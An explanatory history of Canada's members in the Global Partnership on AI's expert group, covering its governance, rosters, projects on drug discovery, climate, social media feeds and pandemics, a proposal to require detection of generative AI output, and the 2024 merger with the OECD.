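# Canada's experts in the Global Partnership on AI, including Yoshua Bengio

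## How GPAI's expert group worked and who sat in it for Canada

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental body that promotes the responsible development and use of AI. Canada and France proposed it in 2018, and 15 founding members launched it in June 2020. Since 2024 it has been part of an integrated partnership with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. GPAI's Multistakeholder Experts Group, a large body of outside specialists, advised the member governments and ran projects.

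Ten people sat in the experts group for Canada between 2020 and 2023. The best known is Yoshua Bengio, founder of the Montréal research institute Mila and co-recipient of the 2018 Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science. He was the first Canadian co-chair of the working group on Responsible AI. Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal later took over the post.

### From panel to partnership

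GPAI began as the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Canada and France had been working on the idea with other countries since June 2018, according to Mila's *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence officially launched*. That December, Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau, Canadian minister Navdeep Bains and French minister Mounir Mahjoubi announced the panel's mandate at a G7 conference on AI. Canada and France made its organisational structure public in May 2019, after a meeting of G7 digital ministers.

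GPAI's original name recalled the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and GPAI kept some of the climate panel's language after the name changed. In its FAQ, GPAI (2021) described its job as assessing "on a comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis" the information needed to understand AI's impacts, which is nearly the climate panel's own wording. Unlike the climate panel, GPAI also took on applied projects.

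GPAI's founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Canada chaired the governing Council for 2020–2021 and hosted the first plenary in December 2020, as reported in Canadian Manufacturing's *Canada concludes plenary of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

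### Who decided, who advised and who paid

Ministers or deputy ministers from every member sat on the Council, which set the direction and made final decisions, including on new members. A Steering Committee of five government and six non-government representatives turned that direction into work plans. The experts group below it had 100 to 150 members, elected its own chair each year and met at least annually. Its members served in four working groups: Responsible AI, Data Governance, Future of Work, and Innovation and Commercialization. In July 2020 GPAI added a subgroup on AI and the pandemic under Responsible AI.

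The OECD hosted the secretariat, while two centres of expertise supported the experts. The Montréal centre, known by its English initials ICEMAI in 2020 and later by its French ones, CEIMIA, supported the Responsible AI and Data Governance groups. The Paris centre, run by France's computer science institute Inria, supported the other two groups. Both centres gave administrative and research help and planned the annual plenary, according to the founders' statement, reposted in FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*.

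In March 2018, before the panel had a public mandate, Quebec announced a C$5 million grant to set up an international AI organisation in Montréal or attract one there. The federal government committed up to C$10 million over five years for the Montréal centre and GPAI, bringing the total to as much as C$15 million. Canada and France were still providing the base budget for projects five years later, according to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023). The experts invited member governments to adopt proposals that needed funding beyond that budget.

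The experts were volunteers. GPAI expected each of them to give about six to eight hours a month, and they had to pay for their own travel or find a government or employer to cover it. Because they had so little time, the working groups relied on the centres' staff and on contractors. The Responsible AI group, for example, first met on 31 July 2020 and had to deliver a study by December. It put the work out to tender, received nine proposals and chose The Future Society, a think tank. Nine of the group's members supervised the work.

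### How an expert got a seat

Experts first joined GPAI through a government or an international body. The 15 founding members designated the first Responsible AI experts, apart from those whom UNESCO recommended, according to GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020). Sixteen countries or international bodies designated the 21 members of the pandemic subgroup, according to GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Working Group Report* (2020). Every member nominated one or two experts to the Future of Work group, according to GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2021), and GPAI's *Innovation and Commercialization Working Group Report* (2021) gives the same figure for its group.

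When GPAI launched, the federal and Quebec governments published a memorandum of understanding that let Quebec take part in Canada's GPAI activities, put forward its scientific views and recommend experts for the working groups. The memorandum was modelled on their earlier agreement about UNESCO. Quebec was not itself a GPAI member, so its recommendations presumably went through the federal government.

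The two sponsoring countries also helped choose who led the groups. Bengio and Raja Chatila, a roboticist at Sorbonne University in Paris, wrote in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on Responsible AI* that Canada and France had invited them to co-chair the Responsible AI group. The Innovation and Commercialization group also had a French and a Canadian co-chair, Françoise Soulié-Fogelman of Hub France IA and Jean-François Gagné of the Montréal company Element AI, who introduced the group in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on Innovation and Commercialization*. Canadians therefore co-chaired two of the four working groups. The first co-chairs of Data Governance came from Britain and Slovenia, and those of Future of Work from Germany and Japan.

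In 2021, GPAI introduced self-nomination and opened 15 places to people who applied directly. Applicants sent a CV and a statement of interest. The centres ran the competition, the Steering Committee selected the experts, and the Council approved the selection. Both nominated and self-nominated experts served for three years. Working group co-chairs could also invite observers to fill gaps in expertise.

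Experts served as individuals, however they joined. The 2020 Responsible AI report states that members act "with full independence", and the working groups' reports carry a notice that the views are the experts' own. The experts were free in what they wrote, but governments mostly controlled who joined, and the Council and Steering Committee directed which topics the groups took up, with the experts' input.

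### The Canadian names

GPAI's rosters for 2020 to 2023 contain the following Canadian members and observers.

| Person | Affiliation as printed | Working group, role and year |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Mila | Responsible AI: co-chair 2020 and 2021, member 2022 |
| Catherine Régis | Université de Montréal | Responsible AI: member 2020 and 2021, co-chair 2022 and 2023 |
| Marzyeh Ghassemi | University of Toronto | Pandemic subgroup: member 2020. Responsible AI: member 2022 |
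| Kim McGrail | University of British Columbia | Data Governance: member 2020 to 2023. Responsible AI: member 2022 |
| Carole Piovesan | INQ Data Law | Data Governance: member 2020 to 2022 |
| John Hepburn | Mitacs | Future of Work: member 2020 to 2022 |
| Sean Hinton | SkyHive | Future of Work: member 2020 to 2022 |
| Alexandre Shee | SAMA | Future of Work: member 2023 |
| Jean-François Gagné | Element AI (2020, 2022); ServiceNow (2021) | Innovation and Commercialization: co-chair 2020 and 2021, member 2022 |
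| Foteini Agrafioti | Royal Bank of Canada; Borealis AI | Innovation and Commercialization: member 2020 to 2022 |
| Marc-Antoine Dilhac | ALGORA Lab | Responsible AI: observer 2020 and 2021 |
| Robert Asselin | Business Council of Canada | Innovation and Commercialization: observer 2020 |
| Neeraj Gupta | Attabotics | Innovation and Commercialization: observer 2020 and 2021 |
| Natalie Raffoul | Brion Raffoul LLP | Innovation and Commercialization: observer 2020 and 2021 |

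The line-up hardly changed for three years. Piovesan and McGrail are in both the 2020 and 2021 editions of GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report*. McGrail also linked that group to the pandemic subgroup, and GPAI lists her as an observer in the subgroup's report on responsible AI in the pandemic response. Ghassemi was in the subgroup from its first membership list, in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's Pandemic Response*. By 2022 many of the subgroup's experts were on the main Responsible AI list, which probably explains why Ghassemi and McGrail are on it.

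Business was well represented. Hepburn ran Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that places student researchers with companies, and Hinton had founded SkyHive, a workforce-skills company. According to GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2020), both joined the subgroup on training. Hepburn also worked on a planned "living lab" for AI in the workplace, and Hinton on workplace case studies and bias. Agrafioti was chief science officer at the Royal Bank of Canada and headed Borealis AI, its research arm. None of the ten members came from a trade union, although the experts group was open to trade unionists.

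The Canadian government very probably nominated the nine members on the 2022 roster. All nine were already in place in 2020, before self-nomination existed. In both 2020 and 2021, each of the four working groups had exactly two Canadian members, which fits a rule of one or two nominees per country.

The rosters do not prove it, though, because the name in brackets after each expert did not always mean the same thing. GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021) lists Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford University under "EU" and Julie Owono of Internet Sans Frontières under "UNESCO", apparently the bodies that put them forward. But Francesca Rossi of IBM appears under Italy in 2021 and under the United States in 2022. Shee, who first appears in 2023, could have come in by either route. The launch announcement named only Bengio of the "several Canadian experts" promised. The rosters also do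 not show whom Quebec recommended. Bengio, Régis and Gagné are the obvious candidates because they all worked in Montréal, but that is a guess.

GPAI's *Innovation & Commercialization Working Groupe Report* (2020) lists Asselin, Gupta and Raffoul as observers. According to the 2021 report, the group's co-chairs, including Gagné, had nominated eight of its 12 observers, mainly for a project on intellectual property. Two of the eight were Canadians, Gupta and Raffoul. Dilhac, a Montréal philosopher, has no country listed beside his name.

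The printed affiliations are also not always reliable. Gagné was a vice-president at the American software company ServiceNow by November 2021, but the following year's roster listed him at Element AI again.

### When Régis replaced Bengio

GPAI introduced Bengio and Chatila as co-chairs on 7 July 2020, and Bengio was still co-chair when he signed the group's November 2021 report. By November 2022, GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* listed Régis as co-chair with Chatila, and Bengio as an ordinary member. Régis therefore replaced Bengio at some point in those 12 months. Early 2022 is plausible because GPAI assigned experts to working groups at the start of each calendar year, but that rule covered membership and may not have applied to chairs. The rosters don't include a date or reason for the change. Régis was still co-chair in November 2023.

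By then Bengio was no longer on the list, and Canada was down from nine members to three: Régis, McGrail and Shee. Most of the first intake left at the same time as Bengio. Of the 30 experts in the Responsible AI group in November 2020, 29 were still on its roster two years later, but only nine a year after that. The likeliest explanation for these 20 departures, including Bengio's, is that three-year terms that began in the summer of 2020 ran out in the summer of 2023.

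## The first projects, 2020 to 2022

### The review and the five committees

The Responsible AI group's first product was a review of what other organisations were already doing. The group hired a think tank, The Future Society, which had about two months to do the work. *Areas for Future Action in Responsible AI* (2020) catalogued 214 initiatives under three headings: ethical frameworks, governance mechanisms, and projects that apply AI to social problems. The Future Society then picked 30 for closer analysis, including the Montréal Declaration, the Asilomar AI Principles and UNICEF's work on AI for children. It judged how useful they were to GPAI, how effective and representative they were, and their potential to spread to other countries and sectors.

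Many of the initiatives had no clear way to measure progress, and many had struggled to get input from a wide enough range of people. The review made nine recommendations. The Responsible AI group should rank global problems by impact, urgency, feasibility and relevance, and set up committees on the most pressing ones and another on governance. It should develop common definitions and measurements of responsible AI, and a method for assessing impact. It should also coordinate existing initiatives, help train policymakers, spread good practice on diversity, and work with bodies such as UNESCO to hear from marginalised groups.

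Bengio and Chatila signed the foreword to the review, and Régis was one of the group members who supervised it.

The idea of committees probably came partly from the group itself, which took it up at once. According to GPAI, the co-chairs raised it with members on 5 October 2020, when The Future Society was only presenting its work plan. They asked for volunteers on 8 November, two weeks before the final report arrived. Four of the five planned committees covered drug discovery and open science, climate change, education, and the governance of social media, each matching a UN Sustainable Development Goal. The fifth would study ways to certify and audit AI systems of all kinds.

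Three of the five themes became projects in 2021. After talks with GPAI's Steering Committee and Council, the group went ahead with climate and social media, and shared drug discovery with the pandemic subgroup.

### Drug discovery

Bengio's biggest contribution was to the drug discovery project, which he led with Alice Oh of KAIST, a South Korean technology institute. Allison Cohen and Elliot Layne, who also worked in Montréal, wrote the report. Cohen led applied AI projects at Mila, and Layne was a doctoral student at McGill University. McGrail was one of more than 25 specialists they consulted. The specialists met about once a month between May and September 2021.

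*Artificial Intelligence for Public Good Drug Discovery* (Cohen and Layne, 2021) began with a market failure in antibiotics. Clinical trials and regulatory review for a drug cost an estimated $1 billion to $3 billion and can take ten years or more. Most candidates fail, so the few that succeed also have to earn back the cost of the failures. A new antibiotic is unlikely to do that because doctors reserve it for patients whose infections resist older drugs, so the company sells few doses. Most pharmaceutical companies have therefore stopped looking for new antibiotics.

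Everyone else suffers when there are no new antibiotics. Cohen and Layne cite estimates that resistant microbes could kill 10 million people a year by 2050 and cost the world economy $60 trillion to $100 trillion by then. Companies also neglect diseases that mostly affect poor people. Between 2000 and 2011, diseases that got little or no attention from the industry made up 11% of the global disease burden.

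AI could make the search for drugs cheaper. Researchers train a model on molecules whose properties they know, such as toxicity or how strongly they bind to a bacterial protein. The model then predicts those properties for untested molecules, and the laboratory tests only the best candidates. Researchers add the results to the training data and repeat the process. In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a model to find halicin, an antibiotic that also works against gram-negative bacteria, against which chemists had found almost nothing new in 50 years.

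The method needs a lot of data, including data on failures, because a model can't learn what makes a molecule toxic if it is trained only on safe ones. But companies and universities often don't publish failed experiments. A company that shares its results gives up an advantage, and since a patent protects a finished drug but not the data behind it, secrecy is often the company's only protection. Laboratories therefore repeat one another's failures, and universities and small firms, which are the most willing to work on unprofitable diseases, have the least training data.

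Bengio made this case himself in Science|Business' *AI-assisted drug discovery held back by private sector secrecy on datasets* (2021). He said that releasing data hurts a company's competitiveness, even though it would help the whole market progress faster. As an example of the benefits of openness, he cited AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind could train it because scientists had been sharing protein structures for decades.

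Cohen and Layne asked governments to pay at several points between the laboratory and the patient:

- **Research.** Governments would fund university work on AI and neglected health problems, on condition that the data and software are open. Some grants would pay for building datasets.
- **Development.** Governments would cover part of companies' costs and promise a reward for good results, with several companies competing. The contracts would require data sharing and rule out abusive prices.
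- **Clinical trials.** Where a promising drug has too small a market, governments would offer companies a financial incentive to test it.
- **Coordination.** An international non-profit would manage jointly funded projects. It could be a new body or an existing one, such as the Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership.

They also asked for AI training throughout the field and for a further study of how to reward companies that share data, for which they sketched three options. A company could earn royalties on any product that others develop from its data. It could get public credit, as academics do, although governments would then probably have to pay more for the original contract. Or a government could pay later, based on how useful the data turned out to be.

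The proposal for open data had exceptions. Sharing patient records would require consent and privacy protection, and researchers should not publish data that could help someone make a dangerous virus.

The economic argument is stronger than the argument about data. Cohen and Layne accept that AI and open science can't fix the market by themselves, because an antibiotic that was cheap to discover still sells few doses. The plan therefore depends on public money, and data sharing is a way to get more out of that money. The industry had not given up entirely, as 23 companies had set up a $1 billion fund for antibiotic development in July 2020, according to Science|Business.

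Bengio and Oh's team spent 2022 promoting the plan. *AI for Public Good Drug Discovery* (Cohen and Layne, 2022), written under Bengio's supervision, reported the views of people in government, industry, health organisations and venture capital. G7 finance ministers had committed to supporting research on resistant infections. But people in the private sector said that existing open datasets were often out of date, poor in quality or unsuited to their needs, so new drug companies had to build their own. This supports the call for public money to build good datasets, but also means that opening up existing data would not be enough.

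The team now proposed a "moonshot" that would connect existing global health organisations with AI specialists. It planned to start by building support in Canada while approaching other countries, and it was considering a Canadian version of BARDA, the American agency that funds medical countermeasures. In October 2022 the project still had no pilot, and the team was working out how to fund one.

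### The climate roadmap

Chatila led the climate committee with Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society, who had been research director on the review that recommended creating it. Bengio sat on the committee but did not write its report. David Rolnick of McGill and Mila was one of the report's four lead authors, and Sasha Luccioni of Mila and Tegan Maharaj of the University of Toronto also contributed. None of the three held one of Canada's seats in the experts group.

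The roadmap made 48 recommendations and was presented at the COP26 climate summit on 8 November 2021, according to Climate Change AI's *Climate Change and AI* (2021). *Climate Change and AI* (Clutton-Brock, Rolnick and colleagues, 2021) divided its advice to governments into three kinds.

The first was to support useful applications, such as forecasting solar power or spotting deforestation in satellite images. Many of these never get beyond the research stage. Governments could set up data task forces in sectors such as energy, pay for a shared international catalogue of climate data and models, and put AI experts on their climate policy teams. Governments should choose projects based on how they affect the climate rather than what technology they use.

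The second kind of advice was about the harm AI does. AI can raise emissions directly, when companies use it for polluting activities, or indirectly, for example by making car travel so convenient that people drive more. Making and running the computers also takes energy. Clutton-Brock and colleagues advised governments not to fund applications that work against their climate goals, and to buy AI services only from companies with a net-zero target that includes their supply chains. They also said that money for making AI more energy-efficient should come mainly from AI budgets, not climate budgets.

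The third kind covered the skills and institutions needed to do this. It included standard methods for measuring AI's emissions, independent assessors, training for officials and industry, and payments so that civil society groups could afford to take part.

Chatila and Miailhe wrote in the foreword that the roadmap was not a delivery plan. It still won more support from governments than the drug discovery report did. By November 2022, GPAI had reported significant British funding for a catalogue of data for reaching net zero, which was very close to what the roadmap had asked for. The City of Toulouse had agreed to a project on sustainable transport. The committee had also produced a report on biodiversity and a guide to AI for the electricity sector, and had worked with the OECD on a report about the environmental impact of computing.

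### Testing social media feeds

Alistair Knott and Kate Hannah of New Zealand and Dino Pedreschi of Italy led the social media project. Bengio was again an ordinary committee member, and Dilhac was an observer.

The project dealt with recommender systems, the software that picks the posts each user sees. The software learns from what people click on, but people can only click on what it has shown them. In *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) worried that this loop could lead users to an ever narrower range of content. Other research had found that people are slightly more likely to share posts that are angry, false or hostile to a political out-group. If the system keeps learning from that bias, it could lead some users to extremist material.

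Researchers had shown the narrowing effect in theoretical models, but on real platforms some studies found serious harm, some found a little and some found none. According to GPAI's summary, the 2021 project report attributed these differences to method. Almost all the studies were done by researchers outside the companies, who couldn't change the recommender system to see what happened.

Suppose outside researchers find that 6% of people who rely heavily on a platform's recommendations view extremist content, compared with 2% of people who rarely use them. The recommendations might cause the difference, or people who already like extremist content might use the recommendations more. The researchers have no way to tell these explanations apart.

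The company can, by assigning 200,000 users at random to two equal groups. Group A keeps the current system, and group B gets a version that gives less weight to past clicks. After a month, 1,200 people in group A have viewed extremist content (1.2%), compared with 900 in group B (0.9%). Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, and with groups this large, a gap of 0.3 percentage points is about six times the typical random variation. The company can conclude that the current system leads about 300 more people in every 100,000 to extremist content than the alternative would.

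Social media companies already run tests like this, usually to see which version of a product keeps users most engaged. The project proposed adding a measure of users' attitudes to harmful content and publishing the result. The companies would not have to reveal their code or anyone's personal data. But a test only compares the versions that a company chooses to try, so its findings depend heavily on that choice.

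The project concentrated on terrorist and violent extremist content because companies and governments were already working together to eliminate it online through the Christchurch Call. It also concluded that each country should decide for itself what counts as harmful content more generally, and listen most to the communities that suffer most from it. The project tested a way of consulting those communities in New Zealand.

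The project's weakness was its dependence on the companies. The New Zealand government invited one company to take part in 2021. In 2022, Knott and colleagues held talks with several, but dealt mainly with lawyers and policy staff rather than the engineers who run the tests. Late that year, the Christchurch Call announced a pilot of the kind they wanted, involving the American and New Zealand governments, Twitter and Microsoft. The pilot would test privacy software from another organisation, OpenMined. News of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter came as their report was going to press. None of the Canadian experts was among its ten authors, although one author, Lama Saouma, worked for CEIMIA in Montréal.

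### The pandemic subgroup and COVI

The pandemic subgroup also began by hiring The Future Society, this time to review AI tools for fighting COVID-19. Paul Suetens, a Belgian professor, chaired the subgroup, and Ghassemi was an ordinary member.

GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020) identified three main obstacles: privacy and medical rules that differed between countries, a shortage of reliable data, and a lack of public trust. Its example of the lack of trust was COVI, a contact-tracing app that used AI, collected more sensitive data than most such apps, and had "faced a major confidence problem in Canada". The passage does not mention that COVI came from Mila, where Bengio was scientific director.

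More than half of the subgroup's 21 members voted on what to do next. One of the three priorities they chose was to help the public understand apps of this kind and how they handle data. This assumed that people had turned away from the apps because they did not understand them, but people may also have understood COVI well enough and not wanted to share so much. The subgroup thought that strict privacy rules were causing missed opportunities, and it wanted to work with the Data Governance group on a different balance. It expected McGrail, its link to that group, to make cooperation easier.

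In 2021, Suetens and Michael O'Sullivan of the University of Auckland led a search for tools that GPAI could help expand. The Future Society catalogued 66, which the committee cut to 26 before choosing 11 as possible partners, according to GPAI's *AI and Pandemic Response Working Group* (2021). These included software that detects COVID-19 in chest scans and models that estimate the effect of public health restrictions. The project was meant as an immediate response to COVID-19, but a year later it had only begun working with five teams on a shared template for modelling pandemics.

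### Small firms and data

Gagné's Innovation and Commercialization group worked on more practical tools. Its main product was a website to help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. AI Singapore, a national research programme, provided technical support. A firm could read about how similar businesses had used AI, score its own readiness and look for a supplier. The site scored suppliers, including on ethics, and listed only those that did well enough.

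Four GPAI members, France, Germany, Poland and Singapore, had tested the website by November 2022. Canada was not one of them, despite Gagné's role in the group. The intellectual property project, which had brought in Gupta and Raffoul, had also produced a short guide for AI start-ups.

McGrail and Piovesan belonged to the Data Governance group. One of its projects examined data trusts, in which a steward manages people's data and has a legal duty to act in their interests. The group looked at how trusts might work for cyclists in London, small farmers in India and climate migrants in Peru. The group also consulted 12 partner organisations in Asia, Latin America, Africa and Oceania to produce guides on data justice, the idea that the collection and use of data can be unfair to groups as well as individuals. McGrail's most visible contribution was outside the group, in the drug discovery and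 pandemic work, where access to health data was a central problem.

### The appeal to governments

By the end of 2022, the experts had plenty of reports and wanted governments to act on them. In their annual report that November, their main request to GPAI's governing bodies was to strengthen the relationship between experts and member governments in 2023. They asked each government to look through the coming year's projects and adopt some, by joining a project's steering group or helping to put its results into practice. Joanna Shields, the British peer who was the outgoing chair of the experts group, more directly told governments to trust the experts, listen to them and turn their research into practical action.

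The experts made this polite request because of the state of the projects. They could write a report in a few months with a small budget and some contractors, but they could not buy antibiotics, require a social media company to run a test or change the rules on health data. By then, most of the projects that had moved furthest beyond a report had the backing of a particular government. Britain, for example, backed the climate data catalogue, and Singapore backed a trial of privacy technology. Bengio's drug discovery plan needed more public money than any of the others, and no government was paying for it yet.

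## Régis as co-chair, generative AI and the merger with the OECD, 2022 to 2026

### The Responsible AI programme

When Régis and Chatila signed an annual report as co-chairs in November 2022, the Responsible AI group still listed Bengio's drug discovery project, along with projects on climate, social media and pandemics (GPAI, 2022). GPAI had merged its pandemic subgroup into the group that February, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI*. A year after the report, the drug discovery project was no longer listed and the group had three new projects, according to IndiaAI's *Leveraging AI Potential By Ensuring Adoption of Responsible AI*. These covered diversity and gender equality, public procurement, and help for AI teams that wanted to expand.

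The diversity team was concerned that AI systems trained on biased data repeat the bias and harm women and marginalised groups. It reviewed research and existing initiatives, interviewed people from those groups and published a progress report in November 2023. A final report and a policy guide for governments followed a year later, in English, French and Spanish. Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila helped lead the project. He was probably not one of Canada's nominated experts, because he was not on GPAI's 2023 roster for any working group. GPAI often brought outsiders into its projects as "invited specialists".

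The procurement project was about a sandbox, a supervised setting in which a public body can try out an AI system before buying it. Aditya Mohan of Ireland's standards authority, who co-led the project, said the team had spent 2023 reviewing what already existed. GPAI credited its experts with drawing up protocols for sandboxes, but the OECD archive of the group's work contains no sandbox report, and its 2024 plan had no sandbox project. The project seems to have ended without a working sandbox.

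The project on scaling has lasted longest. Its experts mentor teams that already have an AI product and want to expand it and make it more responsible. The project reported on its results in 2023 and 2024 and invited applications for a third round of teams in 2025.

The older projects continued too. The social media team worked without the companies' cooperation, using material from two Indian elections to develop software that flags political hate speech. Outsiders could inspect the training data. The group also joined the Data Governance experts to study public registers of the algorithms that governments use, with case studies from Chile, the EU and Britain.

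### The turn to generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the American government soon asked GPAI's experts for a quick analysis of what generative AI would do. The request went to Inma Martinez, a technology adviser who represented Spain and had just become chair of the experts group. In January 2023 she proposed a town hall at which member governments could question the experts directly.

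It took place on 15 May. Governments asked who should be liable when an AI system causes harm, whether general-purpose models needed their own rules, and how people could tell machine-made content from human work. The experts recommended giving scientists and developers outside the big companies the resources to build AI themselves.

Four days later, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima, agreed to start a process on generative AI and called on GPAI to run practical projects for it. GPAI presented this as a result of the town hall, though four days left very little time to influence the summit. By October, Martinez counted 18 GPAI "solutions" to the ten concerns on the G7's list. GPAI also counted 18 projects in total that year, so many of the solutions were probably already under way.

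The Montréal and Paris centres held a workshop in Montréal on 25 and 26 September 2023 to find new projects. GPAI had surveyed governments about their priorities beforehand. Mixed teams of officials and experts chose the problems they thought most important, proposed as many solutions as they could, and developed the best into plans. GPAI reported 80 participants from 18 countries and 44 proposals. CEIMIA's *Activity Report* gives attendance as nearly 110, including 59 government representatives and 19 GPAI experts, two of them Canadian. The representatives and experts total 78, so GPAI probably left out guests and staff.

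The organisers had also planned a session on climate change for the workshop, but they cancelled it because too few people signed up. Two years earlier, one of GPAI's most successful reports had been about climate.

The 2024 plan listed five of the workshop's ideas as possible future projects. One would have audited whether AI developers followed their safety codes of conduct, and another would have coordinated access to computing power. The plan also included a project on the safety and assurance of generative AI, known as SAFE, which was the first to draw on all four working groups.

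### The detection proposal

The Responsible AI group's best-known contribution to the debate came from the social media project. In July 2023 GPAI published *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), which proposed a law to stop a company from releasing a new state-of-the-art model until it had shown that it could reliably detect the model's output. The company would then have to give the public a free tool for checking any piece of content.

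Bengio was one of the 16 authors, along with Chatila and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. GPAI listed Bengio as an "invited specialist" rather than an expert of the group, so he had probably given up his seat by July. He was also an author of the revised version, *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), which a journal published in October.

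The reasoning changed between the two. In July the authors argued that people have a right to know whether a person or a machine produced what they are reading. In October they relied more on particular needs. A teacher needs to know how much of an essay the student wrote, and a social media company needs to know whether thousands of similar posts come from one campaign. They compared the rule to food labelling laws, which require information on certain products because buyers need it but don't give anyone a right to know everything about their food.

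The argument for making the developer responsible is that it controls how the model writes, so it can make detection more reliable than others can. Other people can build detectors that look for statistical signs of machine writing, but those signs fade as models improve. Even in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and studied the risks, detectors were right only 74% of the time in the worst case.

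One way is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the text. In one published method, the model uses each word it writes to divide the vocabulary at random into two halves, then favours one half when it picks the next word. A reader sees nothing odd, but a detector programmed with the rule can count the favoured words. In 200 words by a human, about 100 would be favoured. If the model picks a favoured word 70% of the time, 200 words of its text will include about 140. Chance alone would typically move the count by about seven, so a count of 140 is strong evidence that a machine wrote the text.

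The main technical objection is that a watermark is easy to remove by running the text through another program that rewords it. The new words fall into the favoured half only about as often as they would by chance, so the count drops back towards 100.

Knott and colleagues replied that the company could instead keep a private log of everything its model writes and let people search it, much as universities check essays for plagiarism. A search by meaning can find a text even after someone has reworded it. They expected people to find ways around this too, so they did not want the law to name a method. They wanted it to require a detector that works against the evasion techniques in use at the time, and to make the company prove that it has one. They thought this would make people safer, though it would not be perfect.

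This works well for a company that runs its model on its own computers, but less well for open models, which anyone can download. The developer can't log what a model writes on someone else's machine, and a skilled user can remove the code that adds the watermark. Knott and colleagues pointed out that most open models are modified versions of a few well-known ones, whose licences could require users to keep the detection features. They accepted that state-backed groups would ignore the rule and that the police would have to deal with them. But those groups are among the most likely to run the disinformation campaigns that Knott and colleagues feared.

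False alarms are another difficulty. Nobody would want to check a text against every company's detector separately, so the paper described a single tool that would check it against all the main ones. If the tool used ten detectors that each wrongly flagged 1% of human writing, it could wrongly flag up to 10%. The paper left the acceptable error rate to whoever interpreted the law.

A US Senate committee discussed the proposal at a hearing where Bengio and Russell gave evidence, according to *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025). The paper also credits the proposal with additions to the EU's AI Act, in particular Article 50(2), which requires AI output to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Knott co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent account. The European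 Parliament had also adopted an early amendment on the subject on 14 June 2023, before GPAI published the proposal, although the proposal's authors may already have been talking to EU officials. Some influence on the final article is plausible, but the article is weaker than the proposal because it does not make a model's release depend on a working public detector.

### Money and influence

GPAI had 29 members by March 2024, but its projects still depended on the base budget from Canada and France. According to GPAI, the 2024 plan had 25 projects, and that budget did not cover the 12 new ones.

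By March 2024 CEIMIA had put more than C$3.5 million of seed money into projects and raised over C$7.7 million from other sources. Britain gave C$5.4 million for work on data justice, data trusts and the net-zero data catalogue, and Singapore gave C$1.5 million for privacy technology. The outside money kept projects going, but it also made their prospects depend on whether they appealed to one of a few rich governments.

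According to GPAI's own documents, the experts had limited influence. Martinez wrote that the town hall was possible only because she happened to have a direct relationship with one member government. She asked for a regular way to raise urgent matters with all the member governments, which the experts still lacked after three years. In the plan for the merger with the OECD, GPAI (2024) promised more efficient processes with less cost and duplication. The OECD had its own network of AI experts, so governments had reason to question the need for two.

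Those on GPAI's side said that governments did use the work. Martinez wrote that some of it had gone into "Executive Orders and AI directives", without saying which. CEIMIA classed 34 of its 50 project outputs since 2021 as applied work with a real-world use. These are the organisations' own assessments, and the detection proposal is the only example supported by much detail.

### The merger with the OECD

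GPAI and the OECD announced their merger at a meeting in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024. The new partnership kept GPAI's name and included all OECD members and all GPAI countries, 44 in total (OECD, 2024). It has a Council, a Plenary and a Steering Group, with a secretariat at the OECD, and it admits new members only if all existing members agree. In their Belgrade declaration that December, ministers confirmed that OECD and GPAI countries would take part "on equal footing" (GPAI, 2024). Canada, which had proposed GPAI and paid for much of it, therefore formally had the same standing as the other members.

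The separate experts group ended. In the New Delhi declaration, GPAI (2024) committed to merging the group and its working groups with the OECD's expert network into a single expert community. Taking part now seems to depend less on holding a working group seat than on joining a particular project. In autumn 2024, for example, SAFE sent a call to about 400 GPAI and OECD experts and selected 18.

The centres in Montréal, Paris and Tokyo would all keep an active role after the merger, according to the Government of Slovenia's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* (2024). The working groups finished their 2024 projects, but the reports carry a notice that GPAI and OECD members had not approved them.

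### What became of SAFE

The SAFE project delivered two reports and a database about a year and a half after GPAI approved it. Japan had offered in December 2023 to host a third centre, partly to support research on generative AI, according to the ITU Association of Japan (2025). The centre opened in Tokyo on 1 July 2024, inside the state research institute NICT, and made SAFE its main task. The merger placed SAFE directly under the OECD.

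The plan was to map existing work on AI safety, assess which approaches were effective and feasible, and then present solutions to governments. But the 18 experts did not hold their first full meeting until October 2024 and stopped work at the end of that year, according to NICT's *SAFE Project*. Martinez and Cyrus Hodes led them. The reports were on the OECD's website by September 2025, when NICT (2025) announced them.

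The report by Cortés and colleagues surveys how companies and government safety institutes check AI models. Companies choose their own tests, which nobody certifies. The institutes keep some of their methods secret so that developers can't tailor models to them. The team found it hard to establish how closely companies and institutes cooperate, because much of the contact is confidential. They called for common definitions of terms such as "safety" and "alignment", and for safety institutes to share information about AI incidents, as computer security teams already do.

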